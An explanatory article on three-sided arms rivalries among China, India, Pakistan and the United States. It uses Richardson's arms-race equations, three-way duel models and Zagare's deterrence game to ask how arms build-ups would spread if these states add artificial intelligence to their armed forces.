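# Three-sided AI rivalries in which each state measures itself against a different opponent

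## What is a rivalry in which each side watches a different opponent?

In some rivalries, each state arms against a different opponent, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, which built weapons against each other during the Cold War. Pakistan builds its forces against India, India has to consider both China and Pakistan, and China plans mainly against the United States. A purchase by one of these countries can alarm a government that the buyers were hardly thinking about. Analysts identified this pattern in nuclear weapons and missiles. The same states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces, and how much of the pattern carries over is an open question.

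The fullest description comes from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, which held three meetings in 2016 with former officials and scholars from Pakistan, India, China and the United States. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) describes Pakistan as responding to India, India to both Pakistan and China, and China to both India and the United States. Several participants had first-hand experience of nuclear policy. Khalid Kidwai had run the military division in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons for more than 15 years, and Ajit Bhavnani had headed India's nuclear forces command in its early years. The chain is based on that kind of experience, not on measurements of how much one country's programme changed when another's did.

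### Dyads, chains and loops

A state's *main rival* is the opponent against which it judges whether it has enough of a capability. In a *dyad*, two states arm against each other, and each is the other's main rival. In a *chain*, which needs at least three states, each state has a different main rival. For example, C watches B while B watches A. If A also responds to C, the chain becomes a *loop*.

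Many writers use the term "triangle" instead of "chain". It is a looser term for three states whose relations affect one another, and it doesn't specify who is arming against whom. Dalton's *Strategic Triangle* (2013) places China at the top of a triangle, competing with India and cooperating with Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *The China-India-Pakistan Triangle* treats the triangle and the chain as complementary, with the triangle covering the three neighbours and the chain adding the United States as the outside power with the most influence on them.

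Real cases fit these shapes only roughly. Einhorn and Sidhu's own summary gives India and China two opponents each, and the links differ greatly in strength. Pakistan responds strongly to India. Acton, in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, judged that Pakistan, worried by India's conventional strength, appeared to be building up its nuclear arsenal faster than any other state. India had not responded in kind. It had even shut down one of its two ageing plutonium reactors, although Acton saw that as a political concession to Washington. Rajesh Rajagopalan, who wrote the Indian paper for the Brookings project, likewise found no Indian response to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons. On Acton's reading, Pakistan may be racing India while India races China.

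The link between India and China is also lopsided. Sood (2022), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, wrote that China's growing capability is the primary driver for India, whereas India's is a minor consideration for China. Rakesh Sood is a former Indian diplomat who took part in the Brookings meetings, but accounts of China's view are similar. Lou (2023), in *Geopolitical ‘Entanglements’ and the China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, wrote that Chinese strategists seldom discuss the nuclear issue with India and that China does not want to be part of a nuclear chain at all. There are signs that China is becoming less indifferent. Acton quotes a Chinese general, Yao Yunzhu, who wrote in 2012 that the two countries were "securely locked in a relation of mutual deterrence", and cites a 2015 Pentagon assessment that listed India as one driver of China's nuclear modernisation,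 though not the primary one.

The United States does not feel threatened by Pakistan, so the Brookings chain is not a loop. China also may not have been the main American rival when Einhorn and Sidhu were writing. Matthew Kroenig, who wrote the American paper, called Russia the most troublesome of the new challenges, but the organisers had left Russia out, partly to keep the project manageable.

Friendships between states also affect these rivalries. Acton notes that in 1982 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a nuclear weapon design. The 2005 nuclear agreement between the United States and India covered civilian trade, but it kept a fairly large quantity of Indian plutonium outside international inspection and made it easier for India to use its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Acton thinks the agreement "almost certainly" gave Pakistan another reason to build up its arsenal.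 A diagram with arrows showing who fears whom would omit both episodes. It would also omit the size of each state's response, which determines whether a build-up shrinks or grows as it passes from one state to the next.

### From security dilemma to security trilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes how a state builds arms, puts forces on alert or forms alliances to make itself safer. Other states feel less safe as a result and respond in kind, and the spiral leaves everyone worse off. This can happen even when no state is an aggressor. A later article, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Robert Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up competing and going to war. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that cooperation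 is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains a lot if both sides hold back. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and neither side can tell the other's offensive weapons from its defensive ones.

A *security trilemma* arises when what one state does to defend itself against a second makes a third feel less safe. Acton and Sood both trace the term to Linton Brooks and Mira Rapp-Hooper, whose 2013 chapter dealt with how the United States deters opponents and reassures allies in the Pacific. Sood calls the chapter "the early reference", though someone may have used the term before. A year later Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, applied the term to nuclear-armed states in general, most of which face more than one threat. Koblentz's example in the Los Angeles Times' *How to keep future cold wars cold* (2014)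 was American missile defence, which Washington aims at Iran and North Korea but which Russia and China also react to. In *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age*, Koblentz writes that a change in one state's nuclear policy can have a "cascading effect" on the others.

The Indian submarine INS Arihant is an example of this mechanism. India wanted to be sure that it could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack by China, an ability known as a second-strike capability. Missiles on a submarine help provide this because an attacker who can find launchers on land may not be able to find a boat at sea. Arihant, for some years India's only submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles, was a step towards that capability.

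The Diplomat's *Triangles of Instability* relays the scholar Yogesh Joshi's argument that Pakistani leaders worry India would use the submarine in a crisis to strike Pakistan's nuclear weapons first. If they believe that, they have a reason to fire those weapons before they lose them. Repeated Indian statements weakening the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first have made the worry harder to dismiss. So the submarine may steady relations between India and China, but it can also make a crisis between India and Pakistan more dangerous.

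In a rivalry between two states, the governments can try to negotiate an end to it, each giving up something that frightens the other. India could calm Pakistan by giving up the submarine, but it would then be more exposed to China, and nothing Pakistan could offer in return would make up for that.

The alarm can also spread in the other direction. Acton imagines India producing nuclear weapons faster in response to Pakistan. In this scenario, China correctly sees that India is building more weapons but wrongly concludes that it is the target, so it builds up too. The United States or Russia might then respond to China.

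### What states compete over in military AI

Military AI is a set of technologies rather than a single weapon. All of it depends on computing power, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run large models. The models are trained programs that recognise objects in images, translate speech or write software.

Armed forces use AI models in several ways. Intelligence staff use them to search satellite pictures and intercepted messages faster than human analysts could. Decision-support systems combine reports from many sensors and propose targets or courses of action to a commander. A drone with a model on board can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link, and may find its target with little human help. In cyber operations, models help a country find flaws in an opponent's software, and find flaws in its own before the opponent does. A country can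 be strong in one of these areas and weak in another, and one that buys its chips abroad might still field good drones.

Warheads, by contrast, are physical objects that someone has to build, store and mount, so each arsenal contains a definite number of them. Outside researchers publish estimates of that number for every nuclear arsenal, though the estimates may be off. Sood uses these estimates to show that the world's stockpile fell from nearly 65,000 weapons in the 1980s to 13,080 in the middle of 2021.

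It is hard to say what the number would be for military AI. A model is a file, so an army with one copy and enough machines can run a thousand copies the same afternoon. How much the model adds in war depends on the data behind it, how well it works with existing radios and command posts, and whether officers trust its output. None of this is visible in satellite photographs. A drone looks the same before and after a software update that lets it pick its own targets. Computing power is the closest to countable, since large data centres are hard to hide, but the same data centre can serve both banks and an air force.

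Koblentz warned in 2014 that rapid advances in non-nuclear technologies (missile defences, precision weapons, anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons) would make it harder for states to judge one another's capabilities, leading them to assume the worst and race. Koblentz did not include AI, but the reasoning applies to it at least as strongly.

Purpose is as hard to judge as quantity. Acton points out that identifying the purpose of malicious software is slow and difficult, so a state that found some in its nuclear command system might mistake spying for the start of an attack. Jervis expected the security dilemma to be severe when purpose is hard to judge.

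Governments can also infer less about the intended target of software than of a missile, which matters especially in a chain. India needs no intercontinental missile to reach Pakistan, so when it builds one, other governments can infer from the range that it has China in mind. Some software is clearly meant for a particular opponent (a system that transcribes intercepted Mandarin is of little use against Pakistan), but a program that spots armoured vehicles in drone footage would work on either border after some retraining. Pakistan would have little way of knowing which border India had bought it for, and perhaps not much reason to care.

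### The case against thinking in chains

Some analysts in the region would rather drop the idea. Abdul Moiz Khan of the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad argues that words such as "trilemma" and "chain" shape how policymakers think and make arms control harder. Once analysts start linking states, there is no natural place to stop, and the literature already includes a four-state "tetraplex" and a five-state "pentapolar" system. Each state has its own nuclear posture and priorities, so no single arrangement would suit them all. Linking states also gives them excuses, since India can cite China's modernisation, which China directs at the United States, to justify its own. Khan recommends separating the three states into pairs and reducing risks one pair at a time.

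Khan is surely right that three governments find it harder to agree than two, but the example given is weak evidence. The Conference on Disarmament has failed to agree even on assurances that nuclear states will not use their nuclear weapons against states that have none. However, it has 65 members and decides by consensus, so its failures are a poor guide to what three governments could do. Khan also accepts that developments in one relationship can affect another, and objects instead to the consequences of describing the region this way. Those consequences don't make the description inaccurate.

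Einhorn and Sidhu had already explained why dealing with the states in pairs may not be enough. Pakistan is unlikely to hold back unless India does. India will be very reluctant to accept limits that bind only it and Pakistan, because such limits would reduce its options against China. China may resist limits on its forces while the United States accepts none on the capabilities that worry Beijing. Some participants concluded that restraint by the United States and China might have to come first. Einhorn and Sidhu also listed old conflicts, mistrust, domestic pressure and resentment of foreign interference, any of which could sink an agreement between India and Pakistan even if China did not exist.

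Much of the disagreement is about whom India is really arming against. Syed Muhammad Ali, another CISS researcher, argued in the Pakistani paper he wrote for the Brookings project that India's growing forces are "overwhelmingly poised against Pakistan" and that its best missiles would work better there than against China. If Ali is right, the problem is mostly between India and Pakistan, and talk of China is largely a pretext. Acton's account of India's missile programme, with its emphasis on long ranges, counts against this. Pakistan still has a grievance, though, because a government has to plan for what a weapon can do as well as for why its owner acquired it.

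Analysts can accept the three-sided picture without favoring three-sided talks. Dalton thought the triangle the better tool of analysis, yet concluded that the way for India to solve its Pakistan problem is probably to deal with Islamabad, not Beijing. In Dalton's view, China would press Pakistan to show restraint only if India and Pakistan were already mending relations. The Brookings group drew up its four-way proposals partly by widening agreements that pairs of states had already reached. India and Pakistan have promised since 1991 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every year. In 2007 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Neither promise weakens India against China, as a cap on Indian missiles or plutonium would, and that is probably one reason India and Pakistan could make them alone.

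## How does a build-up travel along a chain, and when does it feed on itself?

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker, wrote the best-known equations for how states respond to one another's weapons. He is famous for his work on weather forecasting, and began studying the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He used a similar method in both fields, writing down what pushes each quantity up or down and then working out where the whole system goes. He admitted that the arms equations show only "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but they are still useful for showing how a third state can upset a rivalry that two states could have kept within bounds.

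### Two states

Suppose that states A and B have arms x and y. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is how fast A's arms are growing. They grow faster the more arms B has (ky). They grow more slowly the more A already has (−ax), because weapons cost money and people tire of paying for them. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and a measures the burden of A's own. The constant g represents a grievance that would lead A to arm even if B had nothing.

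If B adds 100 weapons and keeps them, A builds until the extra burden cancels the extra alarm, which happens when A has added k/a times 100 weapons. The ratio k/a, the reaction coefficient divided by the burden coefficient, is A's *pass-through*. If k is 0.4 and a is 0.5, the pass-through is 0.8 and A eventually adds 80 weapons.

Smith points out that *a* can also stand for the speed at which a state moves towards the force it wants. On that reading, a government with a pass-through of 0.8 wants 80 weapons for every 100 its rival has, plus a fixed number it would want regardless of its rival's force.

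B's response sets off a further response from A, and so on. Each full round multiplies the increase by the product of the two pass-throughs, so the race settles if that product is below 1, or equivalently if ab > kl. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes this condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. The race can settle even if one state overreacts. For example, pass-throughs of 1.1 and 0.8 have a product of 0.88.

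A stable build-up can still be large. If both pass-throughs are 0.8 and A adds 100 for reasons of its own, A finishes 278 higher and B 222 higher. It may also be unsafe. Smith distinguishes the stability of an arms race from strategic stability, and notes that a runaway race could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead of war.

### A chain and a loop

With three states, each equation gains a term for the additional rival. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, write out the system, which in the letters used above looks like this:

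dx/dt = k₁y + k₂z − ax + g

dy/dt = l₁x + l₂z − by + h

dz/dt = m₁x + m₂y − cz + j

Here z is C's arms, and every pair of states has two reaction coefficients, one in each direction. Setting some of them to zero produces a one-way chain, in which B responds only to A and C only to B, or a one-way loop, in which A also responds to C. (In the South Asian case A would be China, B India and C Pakistan.)

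The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. A adds 100 for its own reasons, perhaps because of a rival outside the group, and the other columns give the final increases once all the states have finished responding.

| Shape | Pass-through | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| One-way loop | 0.8 | 205 | 164 | 131 |
| One-way chain | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 |
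| One-way loop | 1.2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In the chain, the increase stops at C because no other state measures itself against C. In the loop, A responds to C's 64 by adding another 51, B then adds 41, and the increases continue around the loop. Each lap is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 times the size of the one before, so each state's total increase is 1/(1 − 0.512), or about 2.05, times its first increase.

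With a pass-through of 1.2, the build-up grows at every step along the chain, so C, the state furthest from the original cause, builds the most. The chain still settles, because a state that overreacts can't cause a runaway race by itself if its weapons alarm nobody else in the group. If the chain closes into a loop, the build-up in each lap is 1.728 times that in the last, and the total grows without limit.

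### When neighbours respond to each other

Real neighbours usually respond to each other, at least a little. Suppose A and B watch each other, B and C watch each other, and A and C ignore each other. If every pass-through is 0.8, either pair would be stable on its own.

Suppose B adds 100. A responds by adding 80, which leads B to add 64. If A and B were the only rivals, the increases would keep shrinking. But C also responds to B's first increase by adding 80, which leads B to add another 64. B's second increase is therefore 128, larger than its first, and its third is larger still. Because B belongs to both rivalries, the increases keep growing, though they would shrink in either rivalry alone.

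Smith mentions this possibility in a sentence: each pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. The exact condition for three states is fairly simple. Take every route by which an increase can return to the state that started it, multiply the pass-throughs along that route, and add up the products. The race settles only if the total is below 1. When all the pass-throughs are equal, this gives the following limits:

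| Who responds to whom | Condition | Stable when pass-through is below |
|---|---|---|
| A lone pair | p² < 1 | 1 |
| A line of three (A and B, B and C) | 2p² < 1 | 0.71 |
| A full triangle | 3p² + 2p³ < 1 | 0.5 |

A triangle has three pairs and two loops, one in each direction, which is why its limit is so low. (Beckmann and colleagues give the condition for three identical states as a burden larger than the reaction coefficient. That is a slip carried over from the two-state case, since each state now has two rivals and the burden has to be more than twice as large.)

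A third state also makes the build-up larger well before the limit. At a pass-through of 0.4, an initial increase of 100 by A grows to 119 if A and B are the only states, and B adds 48. In a full triangle with the same pass-through, A adds 214 in total and the other two add 143 each.

The condition for a race to settle is hard to meet when a government insists on matching two rivals combined. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies together, a pass-through of 1 towards each of them. Even if those two ignored each other, the race would settle only if their own pass-throughs towards Britain added up to less than 1. If all three states try to match their two rivals combined, each has a pass-through of 1 towards both others, double the limit for a triangle. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, also found that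 the build-up is explosive in a race of all against all, where each country fears an alliance of the other two. When two states openly ally against the third, arms in Hunter's model increase at first, until the weaker side approaches parity.

The pattern also appears when the equations are nonlinear. In *The “Long Peace”*, Saperstein (1991) built a nonlinear model in which a single parameter gradually turns a two-power competition into a three-power one. As the third power came in, the competition stayed predictable under a narrower range of conditions.

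South Asia looks more like a lopsided chain than a chain of equals, because China pays little attention to India. Suppose B responds to both A and C with a pass-through of 0.8, C responds to B at the same rate, and A responds to nobody. If A adds 100, B then adds 222 and C adds 178. The race is stable, but the two smaller states together add four times as much as the state that started it. If A also responded to B, with a pass-through of 0.1, A, B and C would add 129, 286 and 229.

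So a build-up does not necessarily fade as it moves away from its source. That depends on whether B responds to C. If B doesn't, the figures fall back to 100, 80 and 64. India seems close to that case in nuclear weapons, given how little it has responded to Pakistan. The same may not hold for drones or military software.

### Richardson's ten countries

*Back to the Future* (Ward, 2020) reproduces Richardson's table for ten countries in 1935, which gives a reaction coefficient for each pair in each direction and a burden for each country. Richardson chose the numbers by judgement, after years of following the British radio and the Glasgow Herald, and described the exercise as "not only of science but also of art or perhaps, alas, of caricature".

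In this table, Germany's reaction to Czechoslovakia is 36 and Czechoslovakia's reaction to Germany is 2, with a burden of 30 for each. The pass-throughs are therefore 1.2 and about 0.07. Their product is 0.08, so the two countries would have settled quickly on their own. But Richardson's ten-country system is unstable, because its determinant (a single number calculated from the whole table) is −0.37, and a stable system of ten states must have a positive one. When Ward ran the equations on a computer, using spending figures from the time, the simulated military budgets of France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all grew explosively.

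That striking result is weak evidence that the model is right, because Richardson filled in the table in September 1938, when anyone reading the newspapers could see that Europe was rearming. Ward also thinks Richardson underestimated how much high spending holds back further increases in peacetime, and a stronger restraining effect would have made the system more stable.

*Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) later gave a general condition for stability, using results from economists' models of linked markets, which have the same form as Richardson's equations. A race among any number of states is stable if positive weights can be chosen so that each state's weighted burden exceeds the total weighted reaction its arms provoke in the others. With equal pass-throughs, this gives the same limits of 1, 0.71 and 0.5.

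### What happens when one state stops

If an agreement freezes A before it builds in the earlier one-way chain with a pass-through of 0.8, A forgoes 100. B then no longer wants its 80, and C no longer wants its 64, so only A gives up anything it would still like to have.

Suppose instead that B and C agree to a freeze, while A stays outside it and adds its 100. C is no worse off, since it would have built its 64 only in response to B. But B has to give up the 80 it wanted against A, and C can't compensate it for that. The Indian submarine in the previous section presented the same difficulty. C would do worse if it froze alone, because it would face B's extra 80 with nothing to match it.

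A one-way loop is easier to interrupt because it has only one route. If A still adds its 100 but then ignores C, the increases for A, B and C fall from 205, 164 and 131 to 100, 80 and 64, even though B still responds to A.

In the lopsided case, B added 222, of which 80 was a response to A and 142 a response to C. If B could stop responding to C but still respond to A, it would add only 80, and C would add 64 instead of 178. So an agreement between B and C could achieve a good deal without A, but the two would have to be able to tell which of B's weapons are for which opponent, and that is hard to do.

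*Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions* (2022) models two opponents with the same back-and-forth structure. In that model, either side can guarantee stability by itself if it weakens its own response enough, but neither can if random shocks are large enough.

With three states in a line, position also matters. B, in the middle, belongs to both pairs, so it can always bring the total below 1 by responding less. Neither A nor C can do this if the other two states are already in a runaway race with each other. But B also has two opponents to worry about, so it probably has the most to lose from restraint.

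Šiljak proved that weakening or removing a reaction can never make a stable race unstable, and that it is likely to lower the final level of arms for everyone. Šiljak was thinking of alliances, which Richardson had represented by setting the reactions between allies to zero. The theorem doesn't cover cases where two states make peace and a third, now more afraid of them, responds more strongly to both. A deal between two rivals might also make a nervous third state react more strongly. In such cases, the stability condition can be used to calculate how much stronger the reactions could become before the race stopped being stable.

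### How far to trust the equations

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) objects that states in a Richardson model make no decisions, and offers a model in which two states choose each period whether to build and whether to attack. Two equal states may stop building at the first level of arms where a sudden one-period build-up would no longer give either of them enough of an advantage. In a Richardson model, they would stop only because of the burden of arming.

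Game theory is good for finding where rational players might end up, but much less useful for working out how they get there or how fast. Kadera, Crescenzi and Zinnes (2020), in *Richardson and the Study of Dynamic Conflict Processes*, joke that the players in game theory "do nothing but think", whereas Richardson's states never stop to think.

The two approaches agree that a third state makes an arms race harder to restrain. Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* treats the race as a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by arming whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody armed. In Zagare's analysis, a third player greatly increases the obstacles to arms control, but all three may still have reason to pause, especially if some of them can form a coalition that benefits its members. Richardson's equations do not model such bargains.

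The basic equations also assume that states respond at once, but intelligence agencies, parliaments and factories take time. Faria and Martynyuk show that a long enough delay can make an otherwise stable pair of states unstable, and that the critical delay is a third of what an earlier study by Hill found. For two states with pass-throughs of 0.8 and burden coefficients of 1 per year, their formula gives a critical delay of about ten and a half months. With a longer delay, arms levels rise and fall in widening cycles.

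This result is less general than it sounds, because Faria and Martynyuk's model delays each state's reaction to its own burden as well as its reaction to its rival. A government therefore keeps building for months after it can no longer afford to. In this model, late intelligence is less dangerous than being unable to stop procurement promptly, because a delay only in noticing rivals' arms would change the timing but could not make a stable pair unstable.

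The equations also have no budget ceiling. Where the table above has "no limit", a real state would eventually run out of money or be unable to get more chips or engineers. A sensible reading of a runaway result is that the states will arm until something outside the model stops them. Economists often add national income to the equations to account for budget limits.

States may also not respond to the *level* of a rival's arms at all. Beckmann and colleagues try a version in which states respond to changes in that level. If both responses are less than one for one, each state eventually returns to the level it would have chosen by itself, so a rival's build-up causes only a temporary increase. The 80 and 64 in the chain would fade away. Beckmann and colleagues are sceptical of the whole family of models, partly because an important prediction failed when they tested it on data from the 1998–2000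 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

Smith also warns that growing arsenals may have nothing to do with rivalry. Two countries can build up together because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both are responding to a third country. Such a build-up is easy to misread in a chain. If India and Pakistan both increased spending on military AI after a Chinese advance, an observer who looked only at those two might conclude that they were racing each other.

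The last problem, and probably the most serious for AI, is measurement. A pass-through of 0.8 makes sense if both sides are counting warheads, but means little if one side builds data centres and the other buys drones. Richardson's equations can handle this up to a point, since x and y don't have to be the same kind of thing. Smith gives the example of castle builders and the makers of siege equipment. Changing the units changes each pass-through but not the product round a closed route, so the stability condition still holds. However, there is no longer a simple way to compare sizes along the chain.

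Brito and Intriligator, whose 1999 article Smith discusses, thought that new military technology might make Richardson's approach obsolete. They meant technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. The leading state then pulls further ahead, and weaker states have a reason to turn to something else. Military software may well have increasing returns, though data and trained staff are harder to copy than the programs.

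Pakistan already responds to India's conventional forces partly with nuclear weapons. It might respond to Indian military AI the same way, by adding warheads or dispersing its missiles to make them harder to find. A researcher who counted only AI systems would then measure a pass-through of zero and wrongly conclude that the chain had stopped at India.

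## What does deterrence theory say when there are three players?

Richardson's equations describe how arsenals grow, but not whether anyone attacks. Deterrence theory is about when the threat of retaliation will stop an opponent from starting a war. Strategists worked out most of it during the Cold War with two players in mind. NSI (2021), a research company that advises the US military, described scholarship on deterring two or more major rivals as "still emerging" and found half a dozen competing names for the situation.

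### The three-person duel

The simplest three-player model is a gunfight, which game theorists call a truel. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles every time. They take turns firing in that order until one is left, and anyone may fire into the air. Flitney and Abbott show in *Quantum two and three person duels* that Alice should fire her first shot into the air. This gives her about a 40% chance of surviving, compared with 31% if she shoots at Charles.

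The place to start is with the duels that follow once somebody is dead.

- **Alice against Charles, Alice to fire.** She gets one shot before he kills her, so her chance is 1/3.
- **Alice against Bob, Alice to fire.** Call her chance p. She wins at once with probability 1/3. If she misses (2/3) and Bob then misses too (1/3), they are back where they started. So p = 1/3 + (2/9)p, which gives p = 3/7, or 43%.
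- **Alice against Bob, Bob to fire.** Bob has to miss first, so her chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7, or 14%.

While all three are alive, Bob and Charles aim at each other, because each would rather end up facing Alice. Alice then has these options.

| Alice's first shot | Calculation | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 | 25/63, or 40% |
| At Charles | 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 | 59/189, or 31% |
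| At Bob | 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 25/63 | 50/189, or 26% |

If she fires into the air, either Bob kills Charles or Charles kills Bob, and she shoots next either way. If she kills Charles herself, Bob shoots next and her chance of surviving drops to 14%. So she is better off missing Charles than hitting him. When she fires into the air, Bob survives 38% of the time and Charles, the perfect shot, only 22%.

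The three-gunmen model is a poor fit for the United States, Russia and China because a gunman who has been hit cannot shoot back, while nuclear deterrence rests entirely on retaliation by the victim. The model also assumes that the players know each other's aim, never run out of ammunition, make no deals and most want to be the only survivor. It comes closest to deterrence when all three are perfect shots. With no limit on rounds, nobody then fires and all three live, because whoever fired first would become a target, though of the third gunman rather than the victim.

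In a truel, the strongest player can attract the most fire, and a weak one can gain by letting the others fight, but neither is a general law. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral chose the next shooter at random each time and found that the best shot is still the most likely to win over the widest range of abilities.

Their figures can also be used to test a truel in which each player watches a different opponent. With hit rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, rational players all aim at their strongest opponent, and the weakest player survives most often (36%, against 29% for the strongest). If the three instead aim in a loop, each at a different player, the weakest survives least often in both possible arrangements (23% and 21%). Rational gunmen would not stay in a loop, because at least one could do better by switching targets. But a state can't choose a new main rival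 every round, because the rivalry may come from a border dispute that began decades ago.

In the first example, if Charles aims at Alice instead of Bob, her best choice is still to waste her shot, but her chance falls from 40% to 29%. Her best choice changes in an open chain, where Charles is busy with a fourth gunman and ignores both Alice and Bob. If Alice hits Bob, nobody left is aiming at her, so she has no reason to miss on purpose. China, India and Pakistan look more like this case than the original one, so the truel gives no reason to expect the weakest of them to hold back.

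### Zagare's game of one defender and two challengers

Frank Zagare thinks the usual theory of deterrence contradicts itself because it requires states to be rational when they are deterred but irrational when they retaliate suicidally. He and Marc Kilgour built an alternative in which every player is always rational. In their theory, a threat is *credible* only if the player making it would prefer to carry it out when the time came.

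Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, extends this theory to three players. If two challengers have separate disputes with a defender, or act as one, Zagare argues that two-player theory already covers them. The new case is a second challenger that acts only if the first one does. The game runs like this:

1. Challenger 1 either leaves things as they are or makes a demand.
2. The defender gives in or refuses.
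3. If the defender gives in, Challenger 2 may make a demand of its own, which the defender can again accept or fight over.
4. If the defender refuses, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. If it presses on, Challenger 2 either stays out or joins in, and the defender then has to fight both.

The players come in several types, depending on what they would rather do at each point.

| Player | Type | Behaviour |
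|---|---|---|
| Defender | Staunch | Would fight either challenger, or both at once |
| | Semi-staunch | Would fight Challenger 1, even joined by Challenger 2, but not Challenger 2 alone |
| | Semi-submissive | Would give in to Challenger 1 but fight Challenger 2 alone |
| | Submissive | Would rather give in to both than fight |
| Challenger 1 | Determined | Presses on if the defender refuses |
| | Hesitant | Backs down |
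| | Cautious | Presses on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join |
| Challenger 2 | Persistent and opportunistic | Would risk its own fight, and would join one |
| | Restrained and opportunistic | Would join a fight but not risk starting one |
| | Restrained and reluctant | Would do neither |

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 games. When all the players know one another's types, each game can be solved by working backwards from the last move. In one game, a submissive defender faces a hesitant Challenger 1 and the most aggressive type of Challenger 2. If the defender gives in to the first demand, it will face a second and give in to that too. If it refuses the first, Challenger 1 will back down. The defender would therefore refuse. Challenger 1 foresees this and demands nothing, so deterrence succeeds even though the defender would not have fought either challenger.

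Deterrence holds whenever the defender is staunch or semi-staunch, whenever Challenger 1 is hesitant, and whenever a cautious Challenger 1 faces a reluctant Challenger 2. These cases make up 26 of the 36 games. In six of the ten games where deterrence fails, Challenger 1 is determined and would have made its demand regardless of Challenger 2. Challenger 2 changes the outcome only in the other four, where a cautious Challenger 1 can count on its help against a weak defender.

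In real crises, governments are unsure of one another's types. Zagare first solves a simpler version without Challenger 2, in which the defender is either staunch or submissive and Challenger 1 is either determined or hesitant. This version has five kinds of equilibrium, or patterns of behaviour and belief that no player has a reason to abandon.

| Equilibrium | When it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
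| Certain deterrence | The defender is very likely staunch | No demand |
| Steadfast deterrence | The defender is less credible, but Challenger 1 expects even a submissive one to refuse | No demand |
| Separating | The defender's credibility is middling | Determined challengers make demands and hesitant ones do not; staunch defenders refuse and submissive ones give in |
| Bluff | The defender is probably submissive and Challenger 1 probably hesitant | Usually no demand, but some bluffing |
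| Attack | The defender is probably submissive and Challenger 1 probably determined | A certain demand, which usually succeeds |

A defender cannot rely on steadfast deterrence, because the conditions that allow it always allow one of the last three equilibria as well.

Zagare then adds Challenger 2 back to the model. A cautious Challenger 1 behaves like a determined one if it expects Challenger 2's help and like a hesitant one if it doesn't. Under the separating equilibrium, determined and hesitant challengers do opposite things, so Challenger 1's guess about Challenger 2 can decide whether there is a crisis. A highly credible defender deters Challenger 1 whatever Challenger 2 is like. When the defender has very little credibility, even hesitant challengers make demands, and Challenger 2 hardly matters. The danger zone lies between these two levels of credibility, and Zagare places it just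 before or just after a rising challenger reaches parity with the defender.

This last step is less secure than the rest because the game includes preferences and beliefs but no arsenals. Linking it to parity therefore depends on assuming that credibility rises and falls with relative power. Zagare also cites research by Danilovic in which a state's credibility depends largely on its interests in the region. If that is right, a state could pass its rival in weapons without changing either state's credibility in a particular dispute. In addition, nobody can measure military AI well enough to know when two states are near parity.

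Zagare advises the defender to concentrate on deterring Challenger 1, since Challenger 2 never gets a chance to act if Challenger 1 does nothing. Zagare admits this seems obvious in retrospect, and much of it does follow from the order of the moves. Zagare also assumes, more doubtfully, that a staunch defender would rather fight both challengers than give in to one. People who worry about two nuclear rivals fear that the second would make the defender give in. Zagare says it is unclear how well the conclusion would hold up without that assumption.

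In a pure chain no state has two challengers, so no state can play the game's defender. India comes nearest to the role, with China and Pakistan as the challengers in either order (Challenger 2 can be the stronger). The game might then describe fairly well a crisis in which Pakistan had to decide whether to exploit a clash between India and China, but it leaves out the years before the crisis. The players' types are fixed, so nothing India buys to look staunch towards China can make Pakistan more fearful or aggressive, and the security trilemma cannot arise in the game.

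### Why three equal arsenals may be less stable than two

Zagare finds danger near parity, but many American strategists think parity helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war. In *The New Nuclear Age* (2022), Krepinevich of the Hudson Institute argues that parity helped to steady the rivalry between Washington and Moscow and that China's build-up will end it. Nelson and O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* (2026), cite Pentagon estimates that China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now, and could have 1,000 by 2030.

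Two states can have equal arsenals, but among three armed states, at most one can match the other two combined. Let the arsenals be x, y and z. If the first two states each match their rivals' combined arsenals, then x ≥ y + z and y ≥ x + z. Adding these gives x + y ≥ x + y + 2z, which is possible only if z is zero.

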